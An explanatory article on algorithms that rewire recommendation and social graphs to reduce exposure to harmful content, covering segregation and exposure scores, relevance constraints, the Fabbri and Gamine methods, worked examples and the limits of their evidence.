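# Rewiring recommendation and social graphs to reduce exposure to harmful content

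## Recommendation links, filter bubbles and what rewiring means

A recommendation system is the software an online platform uses to choose what to show a person next, such as suggested videos, related news articles, accounts to follow or the order of posts in a feed. These systems mostly look for things similar to what a person has already watched or clicked. Since about 2011, critics have worried that this matching draws some people into narrower or more extreme material. Some remedies leave the harmful material online and change the suggestions that lead to it. Computer scientists have developed these remedies using graphs, which are networks of points (nodes) and the links between them. They use the term "rewiring" for replacing one link with another.

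### From lists and follows to graphs

A recommendation graph has a dot for every video and an arrow from each video to every video suggested beside it. For example, suppose a platform has four videos. A is a news report on a new vaccine, B is an interview with a doctor, C is a false claim that the vaccine causes infertility, and D is a call to harass clinic staff. The platform suggests B and C beside A, A and C beside B, D and A beside C, and C and B beside D, so the graph has eight arrows. Real graphs have the same structure but are larger. In *Rewiring What-to-Watch-Next Recommendations to Reduce Radicalization Pathways*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2022) built YouTube graphs of up to 105,143 videos, with 5, 10 or 20 arrows leaving each one. The number is the same for every video in a graph because the app window has a fixed number of slots for suggestions.

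Someone also has to decide which items are harmful. Fabbri and colleagues sort videos into harmful and neutral, while *Reducing Exposure to Harmful Content via Graph Rewiring* (Coupette, Neumann and Gionis, 2023) allows any harm score from 0 to 1. Both studies label YouTube videos by the category of their channel, so a harmless video on an extreme channel still counts as harmful.

In a social graph, the dots are people, and an arrow runs from each follower to the person they follow. Suppose Ana follows Ben and Chloe, Ben follows Ana, and Chloe follows Dev. If Dev posts a rumour, Chloe sees it. Ana sees it only if Chloe passes it on, and Ben only if Ana then does the same. Posts therefore travel against the arrows, whereas viewers in a recommendation graph move along them. Where friendship is mutual, the link has no direction. The platform also has less control over a social graph, because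 it writes its own "watch next" lists but can only suggest that Ana follow Dev.

Findings can depend heavily on how researchers build the graph from data. For *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (2019), Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues collected more than two million non-personalized recommendations between May and July 2019. They made each channel a node, weighted each arrow between channels by how often the recommendation appeared, and simulated a viewer's walks of five steps along the arrows. Some walks started from "Alt-lite" channels (right-wing activists who disown white supremacy). About 4% of these reached an openly white-supremacist "Alt-right" channel when the arrows were YouTube's channel recommendations, compared with about 0.05% when they were video recommendations.

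### Filter bubble, echo chamber, radicalization pathway

Three different worries motivate changes to these graphs, and people often run them together.

The activist and entrepreneur Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" in a 2011 book. The book opens with two friends who searched for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One got news and the other got investment information, as Bruns (2019) recounts in *Filter bubble*. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), Pariser described the bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", which personalized filters construct. Lecture slides from the same year, Pariser and Kemerling's *The Filter Bubble* (2011), list what was new about it: it is unique to each person, invisible and passive. Bruns objects that none of this clearly defines the term. Michiels and colleagues later proposed a measurable definition, quoted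 in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025). They say a technological filter bubble exists when the diversity of a user's recommendations falls over time because of choices by the parties involved in recommending.

The Reuters Institute's *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation* adopts Jamieson and Cappella's definition of an echo chamber as "a bounded, enclosed media space" in which people hear their own side amplified and rarely hear it rebutted. The definition doesn't specify a cause, and some people may create such a space themselves. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026), a survey, defines a test on the social graph. A person is in an echo chamber if they have at least some minimum number of neighbours, all of those neighbours hold views within a small distance of the person's own, and the person's feed draws mainly on what those neighbours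 post.

Fabbri and colleagues use the term "radicalization pathway" for a series of recommendations that leads a viewer to increasingly radical content, even if the viewer never set out to find it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, following McCauley and Moskalenko, define radicalization itself as a change in beliefs, feelings and behaviour that increasingly justifies violence between groups. A recommendation graph can't show whether this change has happened. As a proxy, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used growing consumption of Alt-right videos, which they tracked through comments.

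Each of these claims can be true without the others. Someone who chooses to read only one party's newspapers is in an echo chamber that no algorithm built. A feed that narrows to only football is a harmless filter bubble. A viewer can also follow a pathway to extreme content through unpersonalized lists that are identical for everybody. Some authors define the terms differently. Bruns uses "echo chamber" for groups who prefer to connect with each other (by following or friending) and "filter bubble" for groups who prefer to communicate with each other. Under these definitions, users create both themselves, whereas Pariser stressed that users are passive. Researchers also disagree about how common echo chambers and filter bubbles are, and Hartmann (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examines how much of that disagreement comes from the choice of measurement.

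### A viewer who clicks at random

To score a graph, researchers need a model of how people move through it. They usually use a random walk, in which a viewer watches a video, picks one of the suggestions at random, watches that, and so on. Coupette and colleagues add a stopping probability, α, the chance that the viewer leaves the platform after any given video.

The transition matrix P lists these probabilities, with the entry in row i and column j giving the probability that a viewer at video i goes on to video j. Each row adds up to 1 − α, since the viewer leaves with probability α. In the four-video example, with α = 0.1 and two equally attractive suggestions per video, each arrow has probability 0.45.

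Multiplying P by itself gives the chances of being at each video after two moves, P³ after three, and so on. Adding up all of these, together with the starting video, gives the fundamental matrix:

$$F = I + P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The entry in row i and column j of F is the expected number of times that a viewer who starts at i watches j before leaving. Each row of F sums to 1/α, the average number of videos in a session. With α = 0.1, the viewer always watches the starting video, watches a second with probability 0.9, a third with probability 0.81, and so on, which adds up to an average of ten videos. Coupette and colleagues also tried α = 0.05 and α = 0.2, which give averages of twenty and five videos.

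For a viewer who starts at the harmless news report A, the row of F gives 3.36 expected views of A, 2.14 of B, 3.10 of C and 1.40 of D. The harmful videos, C and D, therefore account for 4.5 of the ten expected views.

Two main scores summarize such numbers. The segregation score is the expected number of steps from a harmful video to a neutral one. Total exposure is the sum of the expected harm over walks from every starting point. Both assume, as the walk does, that the viewer has no memory or preferences and is as likely to leave after a gripping video as after a dull one.

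### Four ways to change what people meet

The list beside C, where D and A each have a 0.45 chance, shows how the available interventions differ. The figures for insertion and removal follow the rule of Coupette and colleagues, which spreads the gain or loss in probability evenly over the other links.

| Intervention | What changes | Effect on the list beside C |
|---|---|---|
| Rewiring | One link replaces another from the same starting node | B takes over D's slot and its 0.45 |
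| Link insertion | A new link joins the old ones | B joins with, say, 0.30; D and A drop to 0.30 each |
| Link removal | A link disappears | A is left alone with 0.90 |
| Re-ranking | The order or selection on display changes; stored links stay | A moves above D, which loses clicks if viewers favour the top slot |

The rewiring in the table reduces expected harmful views in a session starting at A from 4.5 to 3.1. Insertion alone reduces them only to 4.0, because the link to D remains. After the rewiring, users still often visit C because the recommendation lists beside A and B include it.

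Fabbri and colleagues argue that rewiring suits video lists, where a new suggestion has to replace an old one, and that insertion suits web pages, which have room for one more hyperlink. On a social graph, insertion usually means suggesting that a user follow someone new. Re-ranking suits feeds, where the platform can change the order of posts while users go on following the same accounts.

### Keeping the suggestions relevant

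A platform could cut exposure to almost nothing by recommending the same cartoon everywhere. To rule this out, researchers impose a relevance constraint: each changed list must keep a set share of its original relevance, which they measure by normalized discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG. Every suggestion has a relevance score s, and lower slots count for less. For a list of d suggestions, with s_r the score of the one in slot r,

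$$\mathrm{DCG} = \sum_{r=1}^{d} \frac{s_r}{\log_2(1+r)}, \qquad \mathrm{nDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ new\ list}}{\mathrm{DCG\ of\ the\ original\ list}}$$

Suppose three suggestions have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, in that order. DCG divides these by 1, 1.585 and 2, so the original list has a DCG of 0.9 + 0.505 + 0.35 = 1.755. Replacing the third suggestion with a neutral video that scores 0.5 lowers the DCG to 1.655, for an nDCG of 0.94. Replacing the first suggestion with that video instead lowers the DCG to 1.355, for an nDCG of 0.77. Under an nDCG threshold of 0.9, the platform may make the first swap but not the second.

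The papers calculate nDCG differently. Fabbri and colleagues divide by 1 + log₂(1 + r), which flattens the penalty, so the two swaps would score 0.93 and 0.80. Coupette and colleagues define r as the video's relevance rank among all candidates, so a new video ranked fortieth would lower the milder swap's score to about 0.85. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore stricter in Coupette and colleagues' paper. Both papers use relevance scores estimated from data, so a high nDCG is not evidence that viewers like the new list.

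Choosing the best set of swaps is computationally hard. One of Coupette and colleagues' YouTube graphs has 202,075 links. With 100 candidate replacements per link, there are about 20 million possible swaps and more than 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to choose a hundred of them. Both groups proved their version of the problem NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find the best set in reasonable time on every large graph, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. They therefore use a greedy algorithm, which makes the single best swap, recomputes the scores and repeats. This works well when the benefit is submodular, or has diminishing returns, meaning that making other swaps first never increases the gain from a given swap.

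### Four stages at which an intervention can succeed or fail

A falling score on a graph is some distance from what people care about. Between the two lie four stages, and evidence about an intervention may reach any of them:

1. The graph score falls.
2. The platform shows people less harmful content.
3. People consume less of it on all platforms together.
4. Attitudes or conduct change.

A better graph score does not necessarily mean that people see less harmful content, because the graph is reconstructed and the viewer is simulated. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that they treat recommendations as precomputed and fixed, while a live system keeps recomputing its lists and may restore a deleted recommendation. Coupette and colleagues start their walks equally often at every video, which they concede is unrealistic in many applications. People also reach videos through search, subscriptions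 and links from friends. In the four-video example, rewiring removes D from every recommendation list, but anyone with its address can still watch it.

Recommending harmful content less often does not guarantee that people watch less of it. A viewer who wants D can search for its title, click the one harmful suggestion left in a list of five, or go to another site. If they switch sites, the platform's records would show a clear success even though their total viewing stayed the same. Similarly, the Reuters Institute points out that data from a single platform cannot establish whether someone is in an echo chamber, because a person might follow a very partisan community on Twitter and also come across mainstream news on Facebook.

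The step from consumption to attitudes is probably the least secure. People with extreme views seek out extreme content, so their views may cause their viewing as much as result from it. The Reuters Institute's review of research in the United States concludes that like-minded political content can strengthen partisans' attitudes, and that content from the other side can potentially do so too. Party politics and the make-up of people's social circles also matter, and many social scientists consider them more important than media use. Findings also depend on which attitude is measured. Ideological polarization (disagreement about issues) has declined over the long run in many countries, while affective polarization (dislike of the opposing side) has risen in some.

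Different methods provide evidence about different stages. Computation on a recorded graph can show only that the score fell. Simulations add users who respond, but Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, caution that simulations rest on heavy assumptions and may not match real behaviour. Records of what people saw or watched help measure exposure and consumption, but without a comparison group they rarely show what caused a change. Randomized experiments can show this, and can also measure attitudes if they include surveys. Pappalardo and colleagues point out, however, that on social networks what the treated group sees and does also indirectly affects the control group, which can bias the estimate.

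## Rewiring to shorten runs of harmful videos

In 2022, Fabbri and colleagues posed the problem of rewiring recommendation graphs to help viewers who land on one harmful video and then receive almost nothing but harmful suggestions. Their algorithm looks for the few links whose replacement would most shorten the worst runs of harmful videos. At least two later rewiring methods use it as a benchmark.

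### The score, the goal and the permitted swap

Counting the steps from a harmful video to a neutral one is the same as counting the harmful videos watched in a row, including the first. The segregation score z is therefore the average length of a harmful run. Neutral videos score zero. A harmful video u scores one for itself plus the average of what follows it:

$$z_u = 1 + \sum_{v\ \text{harmful}} p_{uv}\, z_v$$

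Here p_uv is the chance that the viewer clicks v after u. This chance depends only on v's slot in the list. The model has no stopping probability, so the chances in each list add up to 1 and only a neutral video ends the run.

Suppose two harmful videos, H1 and H2, lead to each other with probability 0.9 and to a neutral video with probability 0.1. Each score satisfies z = 1 + 0.9z, so both videos score 10. If the platform replaces H1's link to H2 with a link to a neutral video, H1 always leads to a neutral video and its score falls to 1. H2's links are unchanged, but because it leads to H1 with probability 0.9, its score also falls, to 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9.

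The score of the whole graph, Z, is the largest z of any harmful video. Fabbri and colleagues define the k-Rewiring problem as choosing k swaps that lower Z as much as possible. Each swap replaces a harmful suggestion in a harmful video's list with a neutral one, which takes the same slot and has the same chance of a click. Every list must keep its nDCG at or above a threshold τ. Each list is always compared with its original version, so the threshold limits the combined effect of all swaps in that list.

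These rules don't change the recommendations shown beside neutral videos. The algorithm can therefore help a viewer leave a run of harmful videos, but it can't remove the link from a neutral video that led the viewer there.

### Why no efficient method can promise a good answer

The problem is NP-hard, and Fabbri and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a small fixed fraction of the best possible reduction in Z.

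Their proof uses vertex cover, the classic hard problem of deciding whether k points in a network can touch every line between points. They turn each line into a harmful video that recommends the two videos representing its endpoints. Each endpoint video recommends the same two harmful videos, which recommend only neutral ones. If every link has probability 0.5, the line videos score 3, the endpoint videos 2 and the last pair 1, so Z is 3.

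Redirecting one link of an endpoint video to a neutral target lowers that video's score to 1.5. A line video then scores 2.75 if one of its endpoints has been redirected and 2.5 if both have. But Z stays at 3 as long as any line video has no redirected endpoint. If k is the size of the smallest vertex cover, a set of k swaps that doesn't correspond to a cover therefore gains nothing. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1% of the best gain would have to find a vertex cover of size k.

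The construction also shows a weakness in making one swap at a time. Unless one point touches every line, no single swap lowers Z, so a greedy algorithm would find no useful swap even where k well-chosen swaps together would help.

### The greedy algorithm

Fabbri and colleagues nevertheless use a greedy method, because they can find the best *single* swap exactly and fairly quickly.

The algorithm first generates candidate swaps. All neutral videos score zero, so a swap lowers Z by the same amount whichever neutral video it brings in. For each harmful video, the algorithm therefore considers only the most relevant neutral video not already in its list, which is the most likely to satisfy the relevance constraint. It tries this video in place of each harmful suggestion and discards any swap that lowers the list's relevance below τ. In a graph of 105,143 videos, 43% of them harmful, with lists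 of five, this step reduces as many as 13.5 billion possible swaps to at most about 226,000. The shortcut depends on ignoring the videos recommended after the neutral one, and Coupette and colleagues object that in practice a neutral video doesn't end a viewer's exposure.

Next, the algorithm works out what each candidate would achieve. Recomputing all the scores from scratch would mean inverting a huge matrix for every candidate. Fabbri and colleagues avoid this with the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard shortcut for updating an inverse after a small change. They start from a fundamental matrix F that covers only the harmful videos. Its entry f_hu is the expected number of times that a viewer starting at h watches u before reaching anything neutral, and each row of F adds up to that video's segregation score. If a swap removes the link from u to v, which has probability p, the score of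 any harmful video h falls by

$$\Delta_h = \frac{f_{hu}\, z_v}{1/p + f_{vu}}$$

Multiplying the numerator and denominator by p makes the formula easier to read. The numerator becomes p·f_hu·z_v, the expected number of times the viewer follows the link multiplied by the length of the run that begins at v. This product counts some videos more than once, because a viewer who goes to v may return to u and follow the link again. The denominator, 1 + p·f_vu, corrects for this repetition.

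In the example with H1 and H2, a viewer who starts at H1 watches it 5.26 times on average and H2 4.74 times, which adds up to 10. Removing H1's link to H2 gives

$$\Delta_{H1} = \frac{5.26 \times 10}{1/0.9 + 4.74} = 9.0, \qquad \Delta_{H2} = \frac{4.74 \times 10}{1/0.9 + 4.74} = 8.1$$

The new scores are 1 and 1.9, as before. Z falls by 8.1, from 10 to 1.9, since H2 now has the largest score.

Even with this formula, checking every harmful video for every candidate swap would be slow. The algorithm can skip some of these checks because a permitted swap can't raise any score. Suppose the four highest scores are 120, 90, 60 and 20. If a swap lowers the top score to 100, the new Z must be 100, and the algorithm needs no further calculation for that swap. If a swap lowers the top score to 70, the video at 90 might now be the worst, so the algorithm computes that video's new score too. It can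 skip the videos at 60 and 20, because neither can end up above 70.

The algorithm makes the best candidate swap, updates F and the scores, and finds new candidates for the list it just changed. It repeats this until it has made k swaps or no permitted swaps remain. Fabbri and colleagues reported that the running time grew almost linearly with the number of videos, though growth is quadratic in the worst case. Coupette and colleagues found roughly quadratic growth when they timed their own implementation, which follows the original code.

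### Lists rebuilt from a crawl

The YouTube data came from the crawl by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and contained 330,925 videos and 2,474,044 recommendations. Fabbri and colleagues counted videos as harmful if they were Alt-right, Alt-lite or "intellectual dark web" (a loose group of commentators on contested subjects). They made a smaller graph of the 31,524 videos with at least 100,000 views and a larger one of the 105,143 with at least 10,000, and built versions of each with 5, 10 or 20 suggestions per video. Harmful videos made up 48% of the smaller graphs and 43% of the larger ones. The video labels came from channel categories, so any mistakes in those categories carry over to the labels.

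Fabbri and colleagues built the links in these graphs from a square table of how often the simulated user jumped from each video to each other video during the crawl. They applied matrix factorisation, which gives every video a short list of numbers chosen so that multiplying two videos' numbers together roughly reproduces the count in the table. Their version, alternating least squares, fixes half of the numbers, solves for the rest, and then switches. This produces a relevance score even for pairs that the crawler never saw together. Each video's recommendation list contains the videos that scored highest for it.

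Some links in the graph may therefore never have appeared on YouTube, and some that did appear may be missing. The crawl averages about 7.5 recommendations per video, so lists of ten or twenty probably contain many inferred links. The same factorisation supplies the relevance scores for the nDCG constraint. If its estimates of what viewers of a video want are wrong, both the original list and the test of its replacement will be wrong.

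For news, Fabbri and colleagues used the language model RoBERTa to link articles with similar text, and labelled each article reliable or unreliable. They made one graph for each month from August to November, each with 22,296 to 28,861 articles and ten recommendations per article.

### How far the scores fell

In the main tests, every list had to keep 90% of its original relevance. The algorithm made up to 50 swaps on YouTube and 20 on news.

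| Graphs | Starting value of Z | Reduction in Z |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube, lists of 5 | 589 (smaller), 598 (larger) | Over 40% within 10 swaps; no further fall after 30 |
| YouTube, lists of 10 | 719 (smaller), 718 (larger) | Nearly 80% within 50 swaps |
| YouTube, lists of 20 | 328 (smaller), 331 (larger) | Comparable after 50 swaps |
| News, lists of 10 | 30 to 335, depending on the month | At least 60% after 20 swaps |

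These effects are large for so few changes. Ten swaps alter about 0.006% of the links in the smaller graph with lists of five. In the October news graph, which had the highest starting score of the four months, Z fell by more than 80% after four swaps.

Short lists stop improving so soon because of the relevance constraint. In a list of five equally relevant suggestions, replacing the last with a completely irrelevant video lowers the DCG by 15.5% under Fabbri and colleagues' formula, which breaks the 90% rule. In a list of twenty, the reduction is less than 4%. When they varied τ from 0.5 to 0.99, the results for lists of five levelled off after about 20 swaps at every setting except 0.5, while the results for lists of twenty were much less sensitive to τ.

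Fabbri and colleagues compared their algorithm with four alternatives. Choosing permitted swaps at random and fixing only the lists of the highest-scoring videos both achieved little on YouTube. The third alternative ranked all the swaps once and made the top k without re-ranking. It did almost as well as the full algorithm on YouTube, because it mostly picked the same swaps, but fell well behind on news in every month except October. The fourth was RePBubLik, a method for adding links between opposing groups, which they adapted to make swaps. It lowered Z substantially on the smaller YouTube graphs, though by less than their algorithm, and did not finish within 24 hours on the larger ones. On news it did no better than random swaps.

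Fabbri and colleagues attribute part of the contrast between YouTube and news to how unevenly links are spread. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0% if every item receives the same number of links and approaches 100% if one item receives them all. It was always at least 90% for harmful videos on YouTube and at most 50% on the news graphs. Because a few harmful videos on YouTube attract most of the links, rewiring their recommendations shortens runs that begin at many other videos. This fits their finding that the scores of other harmful videos fell along with the largest score.

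### What a run of 590 videos means

A starting score of 589 means that a viewer who begins at the worst video watches an average of 589 harmful videos in a row. At ten minutes each, that would take about four days without a break. The score is unrealistically high because the model assumes that viewers never leave the site.

A large percentage fall in the segregation score Z could make very little difference to a session of ordinary length. In a rough calculation, Z would be 589 if every harmful video led to a neutral one with probability 1/589. If the viewer also has a 10% chance of leaving after each video, the average harmful run is 9.85 videos. Cutting Z by 40%, to 353, shortens the run only to 9.75. For lists of ten, where Z falls by 80% from 719, the run shortens from 9.88 videos to 9.41. Real graphs are less uniform than this, and a new link to a neutral video would help people more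 if it were close to where they start.

The experiments therefore reach only the first of the four stages, a lower graph score.

The algorithm may also not lower the score reliably. Coupette and colleagues ran it on graphs rebuilt from the same YouTube project. They could not identify which version of the data the original study had used, and the same cut-offs for views gave them 40,415 and 150,572 videos. When they required lists to keep at least 90% of their relevance, the algorithm stopped early because it could no longer lower Z. Their stricter way of calculating nDCG may partly explain this. When they also labelled anti-feminist videos as harmful, the algorithm could not lower Z at all. They attribute this to Z being a maximum, since a single video can keep it from falling even if the others improve.

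Their news results were also much weaker than the original ones. On two of their three collections of articles from January 2021, the algorithm found no useful swap. This suggests that the 60% reduction depends on how researchers build the graph, though it isn't a direct replication because these graphs used newer data and a different measure of text similarity.

### Stated limits and a version that learns

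Fabbri and colleagues name two main limitations. First, the method treats every item as either harmful or neutral, which they call "a strong assumption" in a plain-language summary. They propose scores between 0 and 1 instead. Second, the method uses a fixed graph, and they say it needs extending to lists that a platform generates as people watch. They also planned algorithms that would reduce the total segregation of all harmful items directly, rather than as a side effect of lowering the maximum.

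A later method, Deep Reinforcement Learning Graph Rewiring (DRLGR), uses a learned rule for choosing swaps instead of a fixed one (Berjawi, Fenza and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating radicalization in recommender systems by rewiring graph with deep reinforcement learning*). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and gradually learns to prefer those that lead to higher rewards.

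DRLGR uses its own score, Rad(G), which Berjawi defines in a doctoral thesis. A simulated viewer starts at a radicalized video and continues until reaching three neutral ones. At each video, the program calculates the share of linked videos that are radicalized. It averages these shares along each walk and then over all walks to get a number between 0 and 1. Rad(G) measures the mix of suggestions around the viewer, whereas the segregation score measures the length of the run before the first neutral video.

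If a walk's average exceeds a set threshold, the program may replace a link between two radicalized videos with a link to a neutral one. The reward is the resulting fall in Rad(G). A neural network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each possible swap, so in principle the program, unlike a greedy algorithm, can accept a small gain now for a larger one later. However, the reward doesn't account for relevance, whereas Fabbri and colleagues reject any swap that lowers a list's relevance too much.

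Berjawi tested DRLGR on YouTube graphs of 29,732 and 100,536 videos and on three monthly news graphs. A threshold of 0.5 worked best, and with it DRLGR lowered Rad(G) by about 70% after 50 swaps on YouTube graphs with lists of five and ten. Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm usually lowered Rad(G) faster over the first 25 to 30 swaps and then levelled off, while DRLGR kept improving. On the most complex YouTube graphs, DRLGR's reduction was about 20% greater after 100 swaps. On the August news graph, the two algorithms' final reductions were about 70% and 65%.

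The evidence that DRLGR is better is weaker than these figures suggest. The comparison uses the score that DRLGR was trained to lower, while the older algorithm was designed to lower a different one. The main claim is about long-run performance, but the thesis reports no significance test against the older algorithm at 100 swaps. At 50 swaps, it reports significant improvements on four of the six YouTube graphs. One of those four has lists of ten, which appears to be the setting where the older algorithm stays ahead throughout in Berjawi's own curves, so that difference may favour the older algorithm.

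DRLGR also leaves the static-graph problem mostly unsolved. During training, the graph changes only when the program edits it, and no recommender recomputes its lists in response. Berjawi reports that engagement stayed stable as recommendations became more varied, but cautions that the users were synthetic and that real people may respond differently.

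## Rewiring to lower total exposure to harm

The segregation score counts only the harmful videos a viewer watches before reaching a neutral one. Suppose every harmful video recommends only neutral ones, and every neutral video recommends only harmful ones. Viewers then never see two harmful videos in a row, which gives the best possible score, yet half of what they watch is harmful. In 2023, Coupette and colleagues raised this objection to Fabbri and colleagues' method and proposed counting harm over the whole session. Their algorithm, Gamine, looks for the swaps that lower this count the most.

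### Counting harm over a whole session

Each item i has a harm cost c_i between 0 and 1. The exposure of an item, x_i, is the expected harm in a session that starts there. It equals the item's own cost plus the average exposure of whatever the viewer clicks next:

$$x_i = c_i + \sum_j p_{ij}\, x_j$$

Unlike in the segregation score, viewers can leave after any item, with probability α. The exposures are Fc, where F is the fundamental matrix and c lists each item's harm score. In the four-video example about vaccines, a session starting at the news report included on average 3.10 views of the false claim and 1.40 of the call to harass clinic staff. If the false claim has a harm score of 0.5 and the call to harassment a score of 1, the news report's exposure is 3.10 × 0.5 + 1.40 × 1 = 2.95.

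Total exposure is the sum over all starting items:

$$f = \mathbf{1}^T F c$$

Here **1** is a column of ones. Dividing f by the number of items gives the average harm per session.

A three-item graph shows how total exposure differs from the segregation score. H is harmful, with a cost of 1, while N and N′ are neutral. H links to N, and both N and N′ link to H. With α = 0.1, viewers follow each link with probability 0.9.

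| Graph | Exposure of H | Exposure of N | Exposure of N′ | Total exposure | Segregation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.26 | 4.74 | 4.74 | 14.74 | 1 |
| N now links to N′ | 3.69 | 2.99 | 3.32 | 10.00 | 1 |
| N′ now links to N as well | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 |

After both swaps, N and N′ lead only to each other, and a viewer sees H only by starting at H. The segregation score stays at 1 because H always leads straight to N. Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm could not make either swap because it edits only the recommendation lists beside harmful items.

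### What one swap gains

A swap takes the link from item i to item j, which viewers follow with probability p, and points it at item k instead. This changes only one row of the transition matrix, so the Sherman–Morrison formula applies again:

$$F' = F - \frac{F u v^T F}{1 + v^T F u}, \qquad u = p\,e_i, \quad v = e_j - e_k$$

where e_i is a column with a one in position i and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by **1**ᵀ on the left and by c on the right gives the new total exposure. The swap therefore lowers the total by

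$$\Delta = \frac{\sigma\tau}{\rho}, \qquad \sigma = p\sum_h F_{hi}, \quad \tau = x_j - x_k, \quad \rho = 1 + p\,(F_{ji} - F_{ki})$$

If one viewer starts at each item, σ is the expected number of times viewers follow the old link. τ is the difference in exposure between the old target and the new one. Their product would be the exact gain if the swap didn't affect how often viewers return to i. Dividing by ρ corrects for that effect, because σ/ρ is the expected number of times viewers follow the new link.

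In the first swap of the example, i is N, j is H and k is N′. The three viewers visit N 14.26 times between them, so σ = 0.9 × 14.26 = 12.84. The exposures of H and N′ give τ = 5.263 − 4.737 = 0.526. A viewer at H goes on to visit N 4.737 times on average, compared with 4.263 times for a viewer at N′, so ρ = 1 + 0.9 × 0.474 = 1.426. The gain is

$$\Delta = \frac{12.84 \times 0.526}{1.426} = 4.74$$

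which takes the total from 14.74 to 10.00. Viewers followed the old link 12.84 times but follow the new one only 9.00 times, because the way back to N is now longer.

In the second swap, ρ is only 0.70, because the new target N leads back to N′ sooner than H does. Viewers therefore follow the new link more often than the old one, and the gain rises to 9.00.

Coupette and colleagues prove that σ and ρ are always positive, so a swap helps exactly when τ is positive, meaning that the old target has a higher exposure than the new one. Such a swap also never raises the exposure of any starting item, since by the formula the exposure of item h falls by pF_hi τ/ρ, which can't be negative.

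However, minimizing the total affects who gets help first. For example, two harmful videos might link only to each other, with no other video recommending them. With α = 0.1, a viewer who starts at either sees ten harmful videos on average. Redirecting one of the links to a safe video would lower total exposure by about 17. A swap elsewhere that spares the viewers of 1,000 videos one harmful view each would lower it by 1,000, so the greedy algorithm would make that swap first. Fabbri and colleagues' score depends on the worst run, so their algorithm might start with the isolated pair.

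### When the greedy method comes with a guarantee

Choosing the best set of swaps is NP-hard here too, even if every list has three suggestions and every cost is 0 or 1. The proof again uses vertex cover, the problem of deciding whether a limited number of vertices can touch every edge of a graph. Each vertex becomes a neutral item that links to a harmful companion, and redirecting that link corresponds to choosing the vertex for the cover. A swap gains slightly more for every edge that no earlier choice has touched, so finding the best swaps would also solve vertex cover.

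Approximate answers are also hard to guarantee. If the Unique Games Conjecture, an influential but unproven assumption in complexity theory, is true, then no efficient algorithm can always keep its error below some small fixed amount multiplied by the number of swaps.

A greedy method is still guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction if the graph contains enough safe items. An item is safe if it is harmless and no chain of recommendations leads from it to anything harmful. There must be at least as many safe items as there are entries in the longest recommendation list shown with any unsafe item, so that a safe replacement is always available without recommending the same item twice. For example, if every list has five entries, five safe items are enough.

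Safe items matter because they stop swaps from depending on each other. A safe item has zero exposure, so no other target can be better. Two swaps to safe items may prevent some of the same harmful views, but each works without the other, so returns diminish. The three-item graph has no safe item at the start. Redirecting N′ to N would gain only 0.47 as the first swap, but it gains 9.00 after N is redirected. Returns grow in this case, so the proof doesn't apply.

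The guarantee applies to the reduction in exposure, not to the exposure that remains. If total exposure is 100 and the best swaps would lower it to 4, a method that achieves 63% of the reduction leaves about 39. The guarantee also no longer holds if the replacements must be relevant, because the safe items may not be relevant enough for the lists that need them. Coupette and colleagues found enough safe items in 80% of their real-world graphs, including all the YouTube ones, but any platform would want to keep its suggestions relevant, and the evidence for that case comes only from experiments.

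### How Gamine saves time

The simplest greedy method would store the whole matrix F and test redirecting each link to every possible new target. For the larger YouTube graph, with 150,572 videos and five recommendations per video, F has about 23 billion entries, and each round would test more than 100 billion swaps. Gamine uses three shortcuts to reduce this work.

It never computes F. Finding σ and τ requires only the column sums of F and the exposures Fc, and Gamine builds up both by following the walk one step at a time:

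$$Fc = c + Pc + P(Pc) + \dots$$

Each term needs about one multiplication per link. Later terms are smaller because fewer viewers remain. With α = 0.05, 150 terms are enough to keep the error in expected session length below 0.01 videos.

Gamine also searches very few targets. Without a relevance constraint, it searches only the seven least exposed items in the graph when each list has five items. With a constraint, it searches the 100 most relevant items for each video and selects the least exposed one that keeps the list above the relevance threshold.

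The remaining obstacle is ρ, which depends on individual entries of F, so Gamine ranks the candidates by στ alone and then computes the exact gain for the best 100. Coupette and colleagues found that ranking by στ and ranking by exact gain gave almost identical results on small synthetic graphs. With these shortcuts, the running time for a fixed number of swaps is roughly proportional to the size of the graph. All the experiments ran on a six-core computer with 32 GB of memory.

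### Half the exposure with a hundred swaps

The main result is that 100 swaps halved total exposure on the smaller YouTube graph, which has 40,415 videos, with lists of five and α = 0.05. The swaps changed 0.05% of the links, and every list kept at least 95% of its original relevance. An average session of twenty videos included 8.1 to 8.5 harmful ones before the swaps, depending on whether viewers favoured the top slots, so about four remained afterwards.

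These settings suit the method. Gamine achieved smaller reductions with longer lists, where fewer viewers follow each link, and with higher values of α, where sessions are shorter. Short sessions also contain less harm to remove. With α = 0.2, a session of five videos included about 2.3 harmful ones before rewiring.

The concentration of links on a few YouTube videos helps here too. Coupette and colleagues compared Gamine with simpler rules that each use part of its formula. One rule takes the most visited video and redirects its link to the video with the highest exposure. This did nearly as well as Gamine. Another rule takes the video with the highest exposure overall and redirects a link that leads to it. This worked poorly. The most visited videos therefore tend to have at least one link to a highly exposed video, but the most exposed videos often have few visitors. Coupette and colleagues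 conclude that YouTube appeared to recommend very harmful material beside some prominent videos. Their evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, because the visits come from a simulated walk and they inferred the links by matrix factorisation.

When lists had to keep at least 90% of their relevance, Gamine also reduced the segregation score more than Fabbri and colleagues' algorithm, which was designed to lower that score, and it kept finding useful swaps after the older algorithm had stopped. When lists had to keep at least 50%, the older algorithm reduced the segregation score more, but Gamine still reduced total exposure more, sometimes twice as much.

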